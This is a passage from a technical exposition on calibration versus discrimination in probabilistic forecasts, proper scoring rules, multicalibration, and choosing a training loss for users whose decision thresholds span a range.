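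One proposed solution changes how people use the predictions. If users round each prediction before applying the Bayes rule, many cases share the same rounded value, so one can estimate from a sample how often the event happens among them. With 1,000 cases, rounding to tenths roughly balances the error from rounding against the error from chance. In a version with soft bins, the estimation error shrinks at nearly the best possible rate. This version still limits the regret of every user who has bounded costs and responds to predictions in the prescribed way.

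### Guarantees without discrimination

The base-rate forecaster has the best possible result on every measure in the table, yet at a threshold of 0.5 its decisions have an average loss of 0.25 per man instead of 0.15. Decision calibration, U-calibration and the CDL all compare a forecaster with alternatives that have no more information than its own predictions, so none of them includes the grouping loss. Zhao et al. and Tang et al. address this by recalibrating an existing model while requiring that its squared error not get noticeably worse.

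*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) therefore claims only that calibrated predictions lead to better decisions than miscalibrated ones with the same discriminative power. When calibrated models differ in discriminative power, which one is better can depend on the loss. Suppose two forecasters are perfectly calibrated. The first gives half of the men a 30% risk and the other half a 70% risk. The second gives 15% of the men a 0% risk, 15% a 100% risk, and the rest a 50% risk. The second has the better Brier score, 0.175 against 0.21, but at a threshold of 50% its decisions have a higher average loss per man, 0.175 against 0.15.

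Foster and Hart (2026) prove in *Proper Calibeating* that this difference between calibration and discrimination is general. If the calibration loss of a sequence of forecasts goes to zero under the Brier score, it also goes to zero under every bounded proper loss. But a forecaster can match another's discrimination under the Brier score and discriminate less well under a different loss.

Foster and Hart also show how a new forecaster can keep the discrimination of an old one for every user. The new forecaster must group cases by the pair of predictions that it and the old one make, and do as well as if it had predicted the observed rate in each group. Users then have no regret from trusting the new forecasts and lose nothing by ignoring the old ones.

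Multicalibration also uses the inputs, requiring a model to be calibrated within many overlapping groups of cases, such as men with a family history of cancer, as well as overall. Gopalan and Hu describe how a rich enough collection of groups leads to omniprediction, in which, for every loss in a large family, one model does about as well as the best model in a comparison class. This guarantee is stronger than calibration, but it depends on having enough data for each group and on choosing groups that matter.

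### Choosing a loss for a range of costs

If a developer knows nothing about the users, a broad proper loss is the safest choice. As noted earlier, a doctor's regret is at most |q − η|, and this error averages at most the square root of the excess Brier score. An excess of 0.0001 would therefore limit every user's average regret to 0.01. Unlike the calibration guarantees, this limit includes losses from poor discrimination. But the developer cannot measure the excess directly because η(x) is unknown.

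Often the costs are partly known. Suppose patients' thresholds lie between 10% and 40%, and the developer must choose between models A and B from an earlier section. For true risks of 2% and 30%, model A predicted 2% and 15%, and model B predicted 15% and 30%.

| Model | Loss that selects it | Average regret over thresholds from 0.1 to 0.4 | Highest regret in that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Log-loss | 0.019 | 0.075 |
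| B | Brier score | 0.009 | 0.065 |

B scores better under a weight function spread evenly over the range, and by a wider margin than under the Brier score. B is also better for the patient with the least favorable threshold in the range. A developer with some idea of how common each threshold is can express it with a Beta weight function. As with any tailored loss, some weight should remain outside the range, which also protects patients whose thresholds turn out to be unusual.

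Recalibration would make this choice unnecessary. Both models rank the two groups correctly, so isotonic regression on enough held-out cases would change A's 15% to 30% and B's 15% to 2%. Either model would then give the best decisions at every threshold. Recalibration could not do this for a model that gave all the men the same prediction.

A sensible approach for a flexible model with many kinds of users is therefore to train on log-loss or the Brier score, recalibrate on held-out cases (with temperature scaling if there are few), and let each user calculate a threshold from their own costs. With many classes and few actions, Zhao and colleagues' algorithm is a natural alternative.

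Spreading the weight over a range is more useful when the model has to stay simple and still has substantial regret after recalibration. To check this, the developer can recalibrate a model trained on the broad loss and one trained on the tailored loss, then plot each model's average decision cost on new cases against the threshold. If the tailored model has a lower cost across the plausible range, it is the better choice for those users. If the curves cross, the choice depends on how many users have thresholds on each side of the crossing, and a hospital that knows its costs can pick the model with the lower cost at its own threshold.
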